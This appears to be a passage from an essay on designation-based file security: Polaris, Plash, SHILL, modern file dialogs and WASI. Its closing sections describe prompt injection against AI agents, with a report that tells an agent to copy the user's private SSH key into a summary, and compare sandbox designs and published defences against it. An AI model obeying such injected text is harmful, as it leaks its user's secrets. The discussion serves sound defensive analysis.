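This doesn't protect the spreadsheet that Maria has open. If ransomware encrypts the copy, the synchronizer will replace the original with the encrypted version. A synchronizer that saved the previous version before each update would limit the loss to her latest changes. This wouldn't require modifying Excel, because all changes to the original pass through the synchronizer.

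A virus that only adds itself to the spreadsheet is harder to deal with. The synchronizer copies the infected version back to Maria's documents, where it does no harm until somebody opens it outside Polaris. If Maria does that a month later, or a colleague who doesn't use Polaris opens a copy she sent, the virus runs with all of that person's access. The virus had permission to change only one copy of the file, but its authority includes whatever it can do through people who trust that file.

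The original and the copy can also end up with different changes. Suppose `prices.xls` is on a network share and a colleague edits it while Maria has it open. Programs often lock a file to prevent this, but Excel can lock only the copy. Unless the synchronizer locks the original as well, there will be two different new versions, and it will have to discard one or keep both.

### Pets, and the names in title bars

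Polarizing a program means setting it up for use with Polaris. This creates a "pet", a separately configured instance of the program. In the setup dialog, Maria picks the program, names the pet and can list file extensions. If she lists `.xls`, double-clicking any file with that ending starts the pet.

A program can have several pets, each with its own account. Stiegler and colleagues suggest one browser pet for the company's internal network and another for the internet. Maria can let the internal pet save her passwords, because a malicious page in the internet pet can't access them. Under an ordinary access list, two runs of the same browser by the same person have the same access.

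Polaris separates pets from one another, but it doesn't separate documents opened with the same pet. If Maria opens two spreadsheets with one pet, the pet's account can reach both copies, so a virus in one could presumably read the other. Stiegler and colleagues note that polarizing the program again easily undoes any changes a virus has made to the pet's part of the registry. Until Maria does so, the virus may still be there when she opens her next spreadsheet. They say a virus can damage only the file being edited, which is right if they mean at any one moment, but over several weeks it could reach every spreadsheet she opens with that pet.

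Polaris puts the pet's name in the title bar of each window, between double angle brackets, as in `<<InternetExplorer>>`. A program running outside Polaris has no such name. The name also appears on dialogs, so if a macro virus in Excel displays a file dialog on top of a Word window, Maria can see that Word did not request the file. As with Plash's pet names, this protects her only if she checks the name.

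### The file dialog and the unprotected route

When a pet opens its Open dialog, Polaris replaces it with one from its powerbox, which has access to all of the user's files. When Maria picks a file, Polaris gives the running program access to it. Windows dialogs already worked as a request followed by an answer, so this was probably easier to build than Seaborn's equivalent for Gtk.

Stiegler and colleagues contrast this with Java Web Start, a system for running downloaded Java programs, which asked the user to approve a program's requests. The user could hide the question for the rest of the run, but doing so could also let through requests the program had made on its own.

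Using Polaris was optional. Maria could launch ordinary Excel directly, or right-click a file and select "Open" instead of "OpenSafe". The program then ran in her own account with all of her permissions. Stiegler and colleagues present this as a reassurance, because a user who ran into a problem could still get her work done.

The option resembles the two exclamation marks that switched off Plash's restrictions, and it is just as tempting when something fails. An attacker could exploit this with a spreadsheet that displays just a notice that the figures will appear only if the reader right-clicks and selects "Open".

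So Polaris's faults were also security problems, because each one gave people a reason to leave it.

### Messages between windows, and other limits

The most serious fault in the early versions arose because Windows XP let any program send messages to any window on the desktop, whichever account the program ran in. The receiving program could then run commands with its own rights, not the sender's, so a virus in a pet could use an ordinary program on the same screen to do what the pet's account could not. Some messages exploited flaws in Windows services, which gave the attacker full control of the machine. Plash had the same kind of gap because of X11.

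Adam Shostack, a security specialist, saw Polaris at Hewlett-Packard's stand at the RSA security conference and wrote in *Cool Tech At RSA* that it "looks like a winner". He also pointed readers to a December 2004 discussion of weaknesses in how Polaris separated programs. He thought other Windows mechanisms might stop attacks that used those weaknesses, such as jobs, which let Windows restrict a group of processes together, or window stations, which keep programs' windows and clipboards apart.

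The beta of June 2006 closed the gap with a Windows feature that Polaris's developers had found, which blocked the messages. The feature exposed bugs in Windows. With it switched on, for instance, people could cut and paste pictures between programs but not text. The developers worked around this and other problems. Anyone who had used the alpha since June 2005 had gone a year without the fix.

Stiegler and colleagues list other limits of the beta:

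| What the user has | What happens under Polaris |
|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that refers to other spreadsheets | The beta doesn't handle the links well |
| Games that use Direct3D, the Windows system for 3D graphics | Many don't work |
| PGP, a program that encrypts email and files | It doesn't run |
| Cygwin, which provides a Unix command line on Windows | Some operations change access lists in a way that conflicts with Polaris |
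| A program that connects to the network | Polaris doesn't restrict the connection |

The Polaris team had a solution for linked files, but it was not ready in time for the beta. They wanted to let the user grant access to a linked spreadsheet through one more act of designation. In an office where one summary sheet draws on a dozen others, Maria would probably discover "Open" first.

The network gap matters more than the others because it affects programs that otherwise work perfectly. A virus in the pet could send the open spreadsheet to a competitor, and neither the restricted account nor the copying would hinder it. Stiegler and colleagues believed a custom firewall could solve this. A firewall would suit Excel, which can do most of its work without the network. But a browser needs the network, so the firewall would need a rule about which sites each browser pet may contact, and the user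 doesn't provide that rule by clicking on a file.

### The pilot at Hewlett-Packard

From June 2005, 15 people at HP Labs and 10 elsewhere in Hewlett-Packard used the alpha release in their daily work, along with some people outside the company. When the beta came out a year later, the team added four more users at HP Labs and planned to add another 10 to 20 after resolving any problems those four raised. The team also had pilot studies outside the company, at George Mason University's School of Public Policy and with the US Navy in Monterey, and hoped to expand them.

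Stiegler and colleagues report that these users were mostly unaware of Polaris. One executive used it for several days without problems before the team told him what they had done to his machine. Several early users had viruses run in their pets but were not harmed. Some users at Hewlett-Packard visited web pages that contained viruses and reported damage only inside the pet's account. People who consistently browsed with a pet found little or no spyware or adware on their computers.

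The pilot is good evidence that Polaris could run. Excel, Word and Internet Explorer were large programs whose makers had never planned for them to be limited this way, and people worked with Polaris for a year. Nobody had comparable evidence for CapDesk. In at least some cases during the pilot, a real virus ran and did less damage than it would have done in the user's own account.

The team had no comparison group, so its results can't show how much safer Polaris made people. Even without Polaris, staff in a research laboratory may get fewer computer viruses than other people. The finding about spyware covers only those who consistently browsed with a pet, and people that careful may also avoid risky sites. It leaves out anyone who often went back to the unprotected browser, although their experience is part of how well Polaris works in practice.

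The reports also leave out harm that users don't notice. A user notices adware that fills the screen, but not a virus that sends off the open document, an attack Polaris could not stop.

The experience of 25 people also can't settle how easy Polaris was to use day to day. If a fault would drive one user in twenty back to unprotected programs, there is about a 28% chance (0.95^25) that a random sample of 25 would include none of those users. The actual users were not a random sample, and many worked in the same laboratory as the designers, who could help them when something broke. The designers also chose which results to publish.

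A stronger test would have given Polaris to a randomly chosen half of the staff in an ordinary office and compared infections between the two halves after several months. It would also have counted how often people selected "Open" when "OpenSafe" was available. Stiegler and colleagues don't report this, though Polaris's protection depends on which option people choose.

The executive's story is weaker evidence than it seems, because somebody else had set up the machine and he never had to decide which programs to polarize or which extensions to list. He also didn't know that Polaris was running, so he couldn't have known what the names in angle brackets in the title bars meant. Not noticing Polaris may be an advantage in ordinary work, but if a virus displayed a file dialog over the wrong window, he wouldn't understand the one cue that could warn him.

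### DeWitt and Kuljis's usability study

Alexander DeWitt and Jasna Kuljis studied people using the alpha release of Polaris, a test that its designers did not run, and described the study in *Aligning usability and security* (2006). The title reverses that of an earlier essay by Yee, one of Polaris's designers, who had argued that a system can be both secure and usable.

DeWitt and Kuljis found that usability problems remained, and that participants had the most trouble with decisions about security. They also reported apathy towards security among the participants, who "knowingly compromised their security to get work done faster".

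These results conflict with the designers' account in two places. Enough security decisions remained in the study to cause difficulty, although Stiegler and colleagues wrote that treating designation as permission makes "almost all security decisions disappear into the background". This is because designation covers only the choice of a file. Someone still has to decide which programs to polarize, whether two tasks need separate pets, and whether to open a troublesome file without protection.

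The designers also wrote that Polaris avoids "the usual trade-offs between usability and security". The participants evidently faced such a trade-off, since they gave up some security for usability, and the "Open" command made this easy. People who do this knowingly have weighed a delay now against a virus that may never come, so a clearer label would not correct their choice. Participants in a study have even less reason to wait, because they probably have little of their own at stake.

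The study does not challenge the designers' technical claims, and nothing in its findings suggests that a virus could escape from a pet or that Polaris gave programs files nobody had picked. It also examined the alpha. The beta came out only weeks before the conference, which was held in Pittsburgh from 12 to 14 July 2006, according to dblp's *SOUPS 2006*, its entry in a computer science bibliography. Some of the alpha's problems may have been fixed by then. Better software would have given people fewer reasons to bypass Polaris, but it would not have made them care more about security.

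The two groups' findings are compatible if they describe different situations. Someone who opens one document at a time, on a machine that an expert has set up, may notice nothing for days, like the executive. Someone who has to configure a pet, or whose task doesn't fit in one, has to understand what Polaris is doing. DeWitt and Kuljis had no stake in Polaris's success and looked directly at how people behaved, so their study is better evidence about usability, while the pilot is better evidence about whether real programs can run this way for months.

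DeWitt's doctoral thesis at Brunel University (2007) describes a usability study of the most recent software built on published principles for aligning usability with security. This is almost certainly the study of Polaris. He concludes that the goal of being both usable and secure was "not entirely met", and attributes this partly to problems with the interface but largely to what users believed and did.

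His interviews about email encryption suggest that people who seem apathetic about a security measure may still want what it protects. The people he interviewed strongly wanted to protect their privacy with encryption, but almost none of them used it. For Polaris, this means that the effort each protected action takes matters more than persuading people that viruses are dangerous.

DeWitt and Kuljis recommend leaving fewer security decisions to the user, which was also the designers' aim. They also blame the practice of adding usability after a product is finished. That criticism is only partly fair to Polaris, whose designers had considered usability from the beginning, but it does fit the combination of Polaris, Windows and Excel that people used. Windows and Excel were finished products, built on the assumption that a program can open any file. Working around that assumption caused several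 of Polaris's awkward points, namely the copied files, the broken links between spreadsheets and the trouble with pasting text.

### *Not One Click for Security*

Three of Polaris's designers later defended the general idea with a program they wrote from scratch. In *Not One Click for Security*, Karp, Stiegler and Close (2009) dispute the conventional wisdom that security must make software harder to use. Their counterexample is SCoopFS (Simple Cooperative File Sharing), a tool for sharing files with other people and between one's own machines.

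SCoopFS verifies the server's identity, checks that each client has the right to a file, and encrypts files end to end. The user sees none of this. To share a file with a colleague, Maria has to pick the file and the colleague anyway, and those two choices are enough for the system to determine who should have access to what. dblp lists the SCoopFS paper at the 2009 meeting of the conference where DeWitt and Kuljis had presented their study.

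Karp and colleagues credit the result to designing the interface and the underlying machinery together. That agrees with DeWitt and Kuljis's complaint about usability added afterwards, but it makes SCoopFS a weak defence of Polaris. SCoopFS doesn't have to run old programs, such as a twenty-year-old spreadsheet program, under restrictions they weren't designed for. Its task is also easier to suit to this approach, because sharing a file consists almost entirely of designation, unlike compiling a program or following links between spreadsheets.

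In 2010, Karp and Stiegler described an interaction design that they said "never interferes with the user's work". Polaris showed Maria which pet a window belonged to. To follow their later advice that decisions should be visible and changeable, it would also have had to show her which files that pet could reach and let her withdraw its access to any of them.

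## Why these systems were not widely adopted, and what later systems kept

Development of Plash stopped because one person could not keep up with maintaining it. Polaris ended because Hewlett-Packard had no plans to sell it and, by one account, Microsoft turned it down. Later systems kept the trusted file dialog, which macOS and Linux desktops now have, but Plash's command line has no comparable successor.

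### Leonard's trial of Plash

Leonard, who had written about the Plash shell on his blog, also worked on Zero Install, a system that installs programs under an ordinary user's account. Zero Install unpacks each program into its own directory, so it can identify in advance which directories a job needs. It could generate Plash's grants, so users would not have to type them with arrows and plus signs.

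Leonard (2009), in *Plash experiences in Zero Install*, describes three uses he tried:

- When Zero Install unpacked an archive, Plash confined the unpacking program to the new directory, in case a bug in `zip` or `tar` made it write elsewhere.
- When Zero Install compiled a program, Plash let the compiler and its helpers write only to the output directory.
- When a user ran an installed program, a `--sandbox` option could start it under Plash. Leonard had not finished this one.

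He found Plash's command-line interface "easy to use and almost exactly what we need", but he was no longer using it. He gives six reasons:

| Problem | Effect on Zero Install | Where the problem came from |
|---|---|---|
| Plash had a package for Ubuntu's April 2008 release but for none of the three since | People with a newer Ubuntu had no package to install | Too few people |
| Newer versions of `unzip` and `cpio` used a call, `fchmod`, that Plash lacked | Leonard dropped Plash for unpacking | The modified C library |
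| The linker sometimes tried to use Plash's own dynamic linker | Some programs would not compile, so he turned Plash off by default | The modified C library |
| Sandboxed programs ran under a different user number | Users could not reliably cancel a build | The use of user numbers for confinement |
| Plash closed every file descriptor except the three standard ones | Zero Install could not pass data to the sandbox through a pipe | Partly the idea itself |
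| Plash could not run 32-bit programs on a 64-bit system | Those programs failed | The modified C library |

A tampered program could not kill Maria's text editor because it ran under a different user ID, but for the same reason Maria could not kill the program. She could kill its file server to stop it from opening more files, but it could keep using the processor and the files it already had open.

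Closing descriptors caused a different sort of problem, which more funding would not have solved. Plash was right to close them, because an open descriptor is a capability, and a launcher that passed on every descriptor it held would give the program access that nobody had chosen to grant. Closing them, however, means that every program between the one that opens a pipe and the one that reads it has to know about the pipe and pass it along. Leonard could have arranged this for one pipe, but he objected that such tricks "aren't composable".

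The other five problems had little to do with whether naming a file should grant access to it. Leonard concluded that Plash mostly worked with existing programs, "but not quite reliably enough" to be enabled by default.

### One maintainer and Native Client

Seaborn had already identified the shortage of developers as the underlying problem. In *What does NaCl mean for Plash?*, in January 2009, he wrote that the programs needing patches would not be a big problem if more people worked on Plash, but that it "hasn't really caught on, so the manpower isn't there". With too few developers to patch them, programs failed, which put off users who might have become developers.

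A correspondent asked Seaborn which sandbox to build on, wanting each program to see the whole disk while its changes went into a private copy. Seaborn (2009) replied in *What sandboxing would be the best?* that a file powerbox mattered more, because it also stops a program from reading files the user hasn't picked. He thought most of the programs that failed under Plash would be easy to fix, but he did not have the resources to maintain patches for many of them.

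By then he was working on Native Client, which Google had announced in December 2008 as a way to run compiled programs safely inside a web browser. Before such a program starts, a verifier checks that it contains no unsafe instructions, such as those that make system calls. This is hard to check because instructions on Intel-type processors vary in length, and a program that jumps into the middle of a harmless instruction may execute a forbidden one. Native Client therefore divides the program into 32-byte blocks, lets no instruction cross from one block into the next, and allows computed jumps only to the start of a block. The processor keeps the program within its own area of memory.

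Native Client broke compatibility more than Plash did, because developers had to recompile every program. Seaborn thought it also offered more benefits. A recompiled program could run on Windows or in a browser, and unlike Plash, Native Client could block network access and limit memory use. He began adapting the GNU C library to Native Client, as he had done earlier for Plash.

In August 2010 a Plash user asked whether the project was still active. The last release was more than two years old and the last change to the code seven months old. Seaborn (2010), in *Plash status?*, replied that he spent most of his time building and testing Plash for several releases of Debian and Ubuntu, and tended to run out of spare time before he finished. Updating the C library did not usually take much work. He hoped to rebuild Plash on the sandbox in Google's Chromium browser, which would have removed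 the need for a modified C library. Leonard (2010), in *Plash status?*, welcomed the plan and suggested a free service that could build the packages.

### What became of Polaris

Hewlett-Packard backed Polaris. Shostack saw it at the company's stand in 2005 and hoped that the company would "find a way to bring it to market". But when the beta came out in 2006, Hewlett-Packard had no plans to make it a product.

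*What do we mean by Secure?* (Frantz, 2015) is the only account of what happened to Polaris next. Bill Frantz is not credited as an author of Polaris, but he had written a paper with Miller in 2000. He recalls that Microsoft was offered Polaris and decided not to include it in Windows. Hewlett-Packard, he says, did not think of itself as a software company, so Polaris became one of the "good ideas that didn't go anywhere".

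Frantz was writing about nine years later, and he gets at least one detail wrong. He says the powerbox adds the restricted account to a file's access list, but Polaris's designers had explained that they deliberately avoided doing this. His account of Hewlett-Packard's attitude is more believable because it agrees with the company's position in 2006. He gives no reason for Microsoft's refusal.

Hewlett-Packard sold many Windows computers and could have installed Polaris on them without Microsoft's help. But it would then have had to handle support calls from users whose games or encryption software stopped working, and some of the bugs were in Windows itself, which only Microsoft could fix.

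HP Labs was also changing. Fortune's *Turning an idea farm into a hit factory* (2007) reports that its head, Banerjee, wanted to cut its roughly 150 projects to about 30 and favour those likely to become profitable businesses. The article does not mention Polaris, so it is evidence only of how hard it had become to keep such a project going. The team published its file-sharing program in 2009. Stiegler's *Security vs. Security Architecture* (October 2010) lists his affiliation as the laboratory's Exascale Computing group, which suggests a move towards very large computers.

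CapDesk needs less explanation. Its protection covered only programs written in E, and people had almost none to run.

### How many people wanted the protection

Money and staff might have followed if many people had demanded such a system. In April 2008 Toby Murray drafted an article to publicise Plash, which he called "woefully under-hyped". Seaborn, replying on Plash's Savannah mailing list, doubted that Murray's story would persuade anyone. He distinguished four things that could go wrong when somebody installs a program:

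- It might spoil other software by accident.
- It might expose its user to other people on the same machine.
- It might expose its user to attackers outside, for instance through a malicious document.
- It might itself be malicious.

Seaborn wrote that malicious code was a realistic worry for scripts in web pages, but that "few people expect systems to cope with malicious desktop applications". Linux users mostly got their programs from their distribution, whose developers reviewed at least some of the code and had a reputation to lose. He thought the best reason to use Plash was to protect against malicious documents and downloads, since nearly every program handled data from the internet.

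People who have never seen a desktop confine a malicious program may not expect it to be possible, and so may not think to want it. The user who wrote to Seaborn in 2010 had a more pressing need. He ran a wiki whose visitors could rewrite most of its software, so he was deliberately running strangers' code. He reported that Plash had withstood every attack up to then.

Phones avoided much of this problem because their operating systems were new. *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) observes that Apple and Google could build permission systems into their phones from the start, whereas similar efforts on the desktop required developers to rewrite their programs.

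Leonard suspected that Plash would work much better if Linux let an ordinary program give up most of its privileges without changing user. Linux later gained such features, including Landlock, which limits a process to chosen files and directories, but few developers use them. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of nearly every package in four free operating systems during 2023. The share of packages that directly used the systems' sandboxing features ranged from 0.14% on FreeBSD to 1.48% on OpenBSD, and was 0.68% on Debian. Debian's 406 such packages included 97 versions of Firefox, so they represented fewer distinct programs. Alhindi and Hallett found Landlock only in the kernel's own tests and a sample program.

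Landlock was still new then, so its absence is weak evidence. The survey also counted programs that restrict themselves, which often requires reorganising their code, while Plash restricted programs from outside. But hardly anyone used the older features, even though they had been available for years. A better kernel would have solved most of Leonard's problems, but it would not have given many people a reason to want such restrictions.

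### SHILL: contracts for shell scripts

Researchers at Harvard later applied this approach to the command line again, this time with kernel support. *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) describes a language for shell scripts, which are reusable files of commands. A SHILL script receives files as capabilities. It cannot open a file by name and can reach only what its caller passes to it or what it finds inside a directory it has received.

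Every function that a script offers to others has a contract. This one, adapted from an example by Moore and colleagues, is for a function that runs a program to describe a photograph:

    provide photo_info :
      {photo  : file(+read, +path),
       report : file(+write, +append),
       wallet : native_wallet} -> void;

The function takes three arguments and returns nothing. It can read the photograph and get its path, and it can write to the report but not read it. The wallet is a bundle of capabilities for program files and libraries. It corresponds to the installation endowment.

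The contract lists what the function needs, and SHILL enforces it. If Maria passes a capability that allows everything, SHILL wraps it so that only the listed operations work. If the function tries to read the report, SHILL stops the script and identifies the part that broke the contract. Maria still has to read the contract before she trusts the script with her files, but that takes less effort than reading the code.

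Files enter through a short "ambient" script, which can open them by name with the user's access and pass them on, but can do little else. This script fills the role that the shell has in Plash.

When a SHILL script runs an ordinary program, such as `grep`, a module in the FreeBSD kernel confines the program to the capabilities the script gives it. The program needs no changes and no special C library. Any program it starts runs in the same sandbox by default, so compilers started by `make` share all of `make`'s access, as they did under Plash. A script can give each compiler less access if it starts the compilers itself instead of leaving that to `make`.

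Suppose Maria wants to filter the description of her photograph through `grep`. On an ordinary command line she would join the two programs with a pipe, which carries one program's output to the other's input. In SHILL it works like this:

1. The script uses a capability called a pipe factory to create a pipe, and receives a capability for each end.
2. It starts the first program in a sandbox with the photograph and the writing end.
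3. It starts `grep` in another sandbox with the reading end and the report, but not the photograph.

The script's contract limits what the whole pipeline can access, because the script cannot give either program anything that the script itself does not hold. But the first program can still write anything it has read into the pipe. If someone had tampered with that program, it could send the entire photograph to the second, just as Alice could send Bob the file he had no permission to read.

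The endowment was as troublesome for SHILL as it had been for Plash. Even `cat` needs eight capabilities for libraries and settings, besides those for its program file, input and output. SHILL fills the wallet by running `ldd`, which Seaborn had suggested Plash users run by hand, and adding other files that certain libraries are known to need. This method missed some files. In one test, a compiler could not find its libraries, and then a related tool failed because it could not write to `/tmp`. The researchers granted `/tmp` under a contract that let programs use only the files they had created there. Such a rule would probably also have defeated Tom's hard link to Maria's `.bashrc`.

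Moore and colleagues tried SHILL on four jobs:

| Job | Lines of SHILL | What the contracts ensured | Running time, compared with no SHILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading students' programs | 94 | No student's program could reach another student's files | 1.13 times |
| Downloading, building and installing the Emacs editor | 205 | Only the download step could use the network | No significant difference |
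| Running the Apache web server | 57 | Apache could read its pages and settings but not change them | At most 1.21 times |
| Searching the C files in FreeBSD's source code | 69 | Each `grep` could read only the file it was searching | 6.01 times |

The search was slow because it started 15,292 sandboxes, one for each matching file. A simpler version ran the whole search in one sandbox and took at most 1.21 times as long as usual, but it let `grep` read the entire source directory. SHILL's startup time also slowed very short jobs. Removing Emacs took 6.61 times as long in a sandbox, but that was only 0.82 seconds, of which 0.65 seconds was startup.

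These delays would be tolerable for most scripts, but the extra writing is a bigger problem. The grading job took 61 lines in Bash, and one of the researchers' examples needs two files and 22 lines to run one program on one photograph. SHILL's kernel module avoided most of the trouble Plash had with its C library. But Moore and colleagues note that SHILL "is not an interactive shell", and Maria would not want to write a contract every time she copied a letter.

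### The file dialog on macOS and Linux

The powerbox is now part of macOS. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, a sandboxed program starts with a private directory. The system runs the Open and Save dialogs outside the program and adds whatever the user picks to the program's sandbox. Dragging a file to the program's icon has the same effect. Apple also kept the name for a time. A developer who signed as Jonny quoted a passage from Apple's design guide that calls the mechanism "Powerbox".

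On Linux, sandboxed programs use portals, services outside the sandbox that perform tasks for them. Flatpak, a system for packaging and confining desktop programs, has a portal for choosing files. According to Flatpak's *File Chooser*, the program sends a request and the desktop shows a file dialog. Snap, a rival packaging system, uses the same portals.

In 2005, Seaborn asked the Gtk developers for a dialog that worked this way, and Gtk got one ten years later. In *Native file choosers in Gtk+*, intrigeri (2015) told the AppArmor developers about it, describing it as progress on "security by designation".

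Apple and the Linux developers ran into many of the difficulties that the earlier designers had met:

| Difficulty | What current systems do |
|---|---|
| A program wants to reopen a recent file | macOS lets the program save a "bookmark" that renews the grant; on Linux the grant lasts across sessions |
| A document refers to other files | macOS lets a program declare related file types, or store bookmarks inside a project file |
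| A project has many files | The user can pick a directory, which grants everything below it |
| A backup program needs the whole disk | On macOS, the user turns on full disk access in the system's settings |
| The program sees a different path from the one the user picked | Linux portals accept this; a newer addition lets the program look up the real path |

Snapcraft's *XDG Desktop Portals* describes how a chosen file appears to the program in a special directory with a generated name. The program therefore sees a different path from the one the user chose, which is the drawback that had made Seaborn reject Hearn's design for Gtk. The document also lists faults, such as executable files losing their permission to run.

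Linked files still cause trouble on the Mac. *Apple Sandbox*, a developer's forum post, describes the developer's music program, which could open the instrument file its user picked but not the recordings listed in that file, though they were in the same directory. Polaris's users had the same problem with linked spreadsheets. The problem has outlasted Polaris and occurs on a far better-funded system, which is good evidence that it comes from giving a program only the files its user names, rather than from retrofitting.

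How widely people rely on these dialogs is hard to measure. Apple requires the sandbox for programs in its Mac App Store, but developers can distribute programs elsewhere without it. On Linux, Flathub is the main source of Flatpak programs. Its *2025 Year in Review* counts 438.2 million downloads in 2025, 21.6% more than in 2024, and Linuxiac's *Flathub Sees Over 435 Million Downloads in 2025* gives 27.3 million for 2020. Flatpak puts the number of programs at more than 3,200.

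Those downloads include many programs that don't depend on the dialog for access. A Flatpak program can have standing permission to read the user's directories, and an answer on Flathub's forum, in *How to have persistent Unix File Descriptors between sandbox and host?*, recommends broader permissions as "the easiest way" around a missing feature. Programs outside any sandbox use the portals too. For example, ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal* notes that Firefox can use them to show the same dialog as the rest of the desktop. If Firefox is running without a sandbox, the dialog gives it no access it didn't already have.

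### Directories for WebAssembly programs

Google announced in 2017 that it would phase out Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that all the main browsers support. WebAssembly programs can also run outside a browser, through a standard interface called WASI. A program that uses WASI has no access to files until whoever starts it hands it an open directory, and it can then open only what lies inside. With Wasmtime, one of the programs that run WebAssembly, Maria could search her documents like this:

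    wasmtime --dir=Documents search.wasm invoice Documents

This resembles `pola-run`, but Maria has to name the directory twice, once to grant it and once to tell the program where to search, because naming it as an argument grants nothing. WASI therefore kept the capability but dropped Plash's way of deriving the grant from the command. WASI also helps only with programs compiled for WebAssembly, which excludes the `gcc` and `make` on an ordinary Linux machine. Most people use WebAssembly inside web pages, where no one gives the program a directory.

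### Why the dialog spread and the shell did not

Thousands of programs share a single file dialog. When Apple moved its dialog into a separate process, programs could still request it much as before, and users saw no change. Command-line programs have no such shared component, so Plash relied on users to type arrows and quotation marks to specify which files a program could use.

The Plash shell offered only security, but developers had other reasons to adopt the new dialogs. One was access to Apple's store. On Linux, the portals gave programs dialogs that matched the desktop and a way to share the screen. When users asked Mozilla to switch Firefox to the desktop's own dialog, one said it would be "great" to have the same file picker as everything else. Another pointed out that the Flatpak version would no longer need standing access to the downloads directory.

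Apple's sandbox also doesn't give a command-line tool access to the files its user names. *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments*, a blog post last updated in 2024, quotes a developer who wanted a sandboxed tool to open files whose paths its user typed. The tool could not show an Open dialog, so the developer had a companion program show one and pass the resulting access to the tool while both were running. The blogger calls this "a mess" and argues that a tool started from a terminal should have "whatever access my current Terminal window does".

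The blogger wants programs to have ambient authority. People who work at a command line have often chosen their tools carefully, and they lose time whenever one fails. They also run many commands from scripts, where a program supplies the file names and no user is present to choose them.

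## Who chooses the files when a language model writes the command

An agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands and reading their results. Suppose Maria asks an agent to "Put a summary of report.txt in summary.txt". The software around the model sends it her request, and the model responds with a command such as `cat report.txt`. The software runs the command in a shell and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. The model now writes the kind of command that Maria used to type, and she may never see it.

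The model receives the report's contents as text, just as it received her request. The agent may therefore follow text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user, which is called prompt injection. A stranger who wrote the report could include a sentence addressed to the agent. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the agent may then send the user's data to the attacker or take actions the user never requested.

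The case for treating the naming of a file as permission to use it had four premises. A model at the keyboard weakens some of them more than others:

- **The user already picks out the files.** Maria did so here, in her request. If she had written "fix the failing build", she would have named none.
- **The program cannot fake that act.** `cat` still can't, but the author of a document can now influence the choice without deceiving Maria at all.
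- **Those files are nearly all that the job needs.** This is true of a summary and false of most programming.
- **Whatever else the program needs is the same on every run.** This still holds for libraries and fonts. The agent also needs an installation endowment of its own, which usually includes a network connection to the company that runs the model.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also points out that the developer of an ordinary program can write down what it needs, while an agent has only a user, who describes the task in plain language and may know nothing about security.

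### One request under three arrangements

Suppose the report contains a line telling the agent to read Maria's private key and put it in the summary, and the model complies. Many models would ignore such a line, but Commey notes in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) that attackers who adapt to the defences built into models still get past them.

In an ordinary shell, the agent runs `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The `cat` process runs under Maria's user ID, so it can read her private SSH key, and the agent copies the key into `summary.txt`.

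A shell like Plash's has all of Maria's access and grants each program the files named in its command. If the agent types the same command there, the shell gives `cat` read access to the key. `cat` receives only that one file, as it should, but the agent now has the key. The shell is a confused deputy because it uses Maria's authority on a filename that came from whoever wrote the report.

In the third arrangement, Maria picks both files when she starts the task, and the agent starts with its endowment, read access to `report.txt` and write access to `summary.txt`. It types the same command, but its file namespace contains no private key, and no shell it starts has any further access to pass on. The injected text can still make the agent write a false summary. If the agent can reach arbitrary websites, the text can also make it send the report to one of them.

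The outcome is different if the agent behaves well and the fault is in a program it runs:

| Arrangement | A misled agent names the private key | A tampered `cat`, run on `report.txt`, tries to open the key |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shell | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Plash-like shell with all of Maria's access | Succeeds | Fails |
| Ordinary shell, agent started with only the two files | Fails | Fails |

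Grants for each command protect against a faulty or malicious program, but only a limit on the agent protects against choices the agent makes when it has been misled. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a limit should keep working as models improve, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however cleverly it reasons. That is right, but the limit doesn't stop the agent from misusing the credentials it has received.

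### When both limits are needed

In the bottom row of the table, a limit on the agent appears sufficient only because this agent has access to so little. Suppose instead that Maria's agent maintains her website. It needs the password for publishing pages, so its restrictions have to allow access to the password file. It also runs a formatting tool that a stranger wrote. The programs that an agent starts inherit its restrictions, as *Permission Denied* (2026) describes for its own test environments, so the formatter can read the password too. A Plash-like shell running within those restrictions would give the formatter only the page named in the command.

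Attacks through programs are hard to spot from what the agent does. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a proposed change to a program, as advertised, but also silently deletes a system file. The agent has good reason to call the tool, and the tool's output looks normal. Plash's default grants would have stopped the deletion because they make `/etc`, where the file is, read-only.

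Joos and Pradel built 340 attacks on programming agents, using either prompt injection or malicious tools, scripts or project files. Of these, 99.41% succeeded against an unsupervised agent. AgentBouncer reduced this to 10.59% by intercepting requests for files and network connections as programs make them. It handles routine requests using fixed rules and earlier decisions, and a second language model decides the rest based on the task and the current command. This added 47 seconds to an average task. Joos and Pradel prefer to have a model judge requests because they find fixed policies too loose, too tight or both. They did not test grants that change with every command, and their criticism doesn't obviously apply to such grants.

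The `chroot` that Seaborn added to Plash already allowed one limit inside another. Maria's request could set the outer limit, and each command the agent writes could set a narrower one inside it.

Commey built a recent two-layer system for macOS. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can do little except send requests to a broker, a trusted process that does the job of Plash's file server. The broker follows any symbolic links before it decides on a request, then checks that the file it opened is the one it approved. These steps guard against the planted link that defeated Plash's shell. Every program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox, generated from the same policy. This sandbox is looser than Plash's because it gives the program access to the whole project except for sensitive files, regardless of which files the command names.

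Commey tested the two-layer system against 74 attacks, assuming the attacker already had complete control of the agent. A plain list of permitted tools let 66 attacks succeed, while the two-layer system let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to review. It also completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with 8 approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 full workflows, which gives people a strong reason to turn the protection off.

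Sometimes a program needs a file that the agent must not see. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a fluid simulation program that cannot compile without files containing a research group's unpublished models. The group wants an agent to edit the rest of the code, compile it and correct the errors. The agent starts the compiler, so none of the enforced limits available to Roy could distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's. Roy's best approximation is a separate trusted account that compiles the code on request, much like Plash's executable objects, which had access to files their callers could not open. Even then, the compiler's error messages contain lines from the files it reads, and the agent needs those messages to fix the errors.

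### When the request does not name the files

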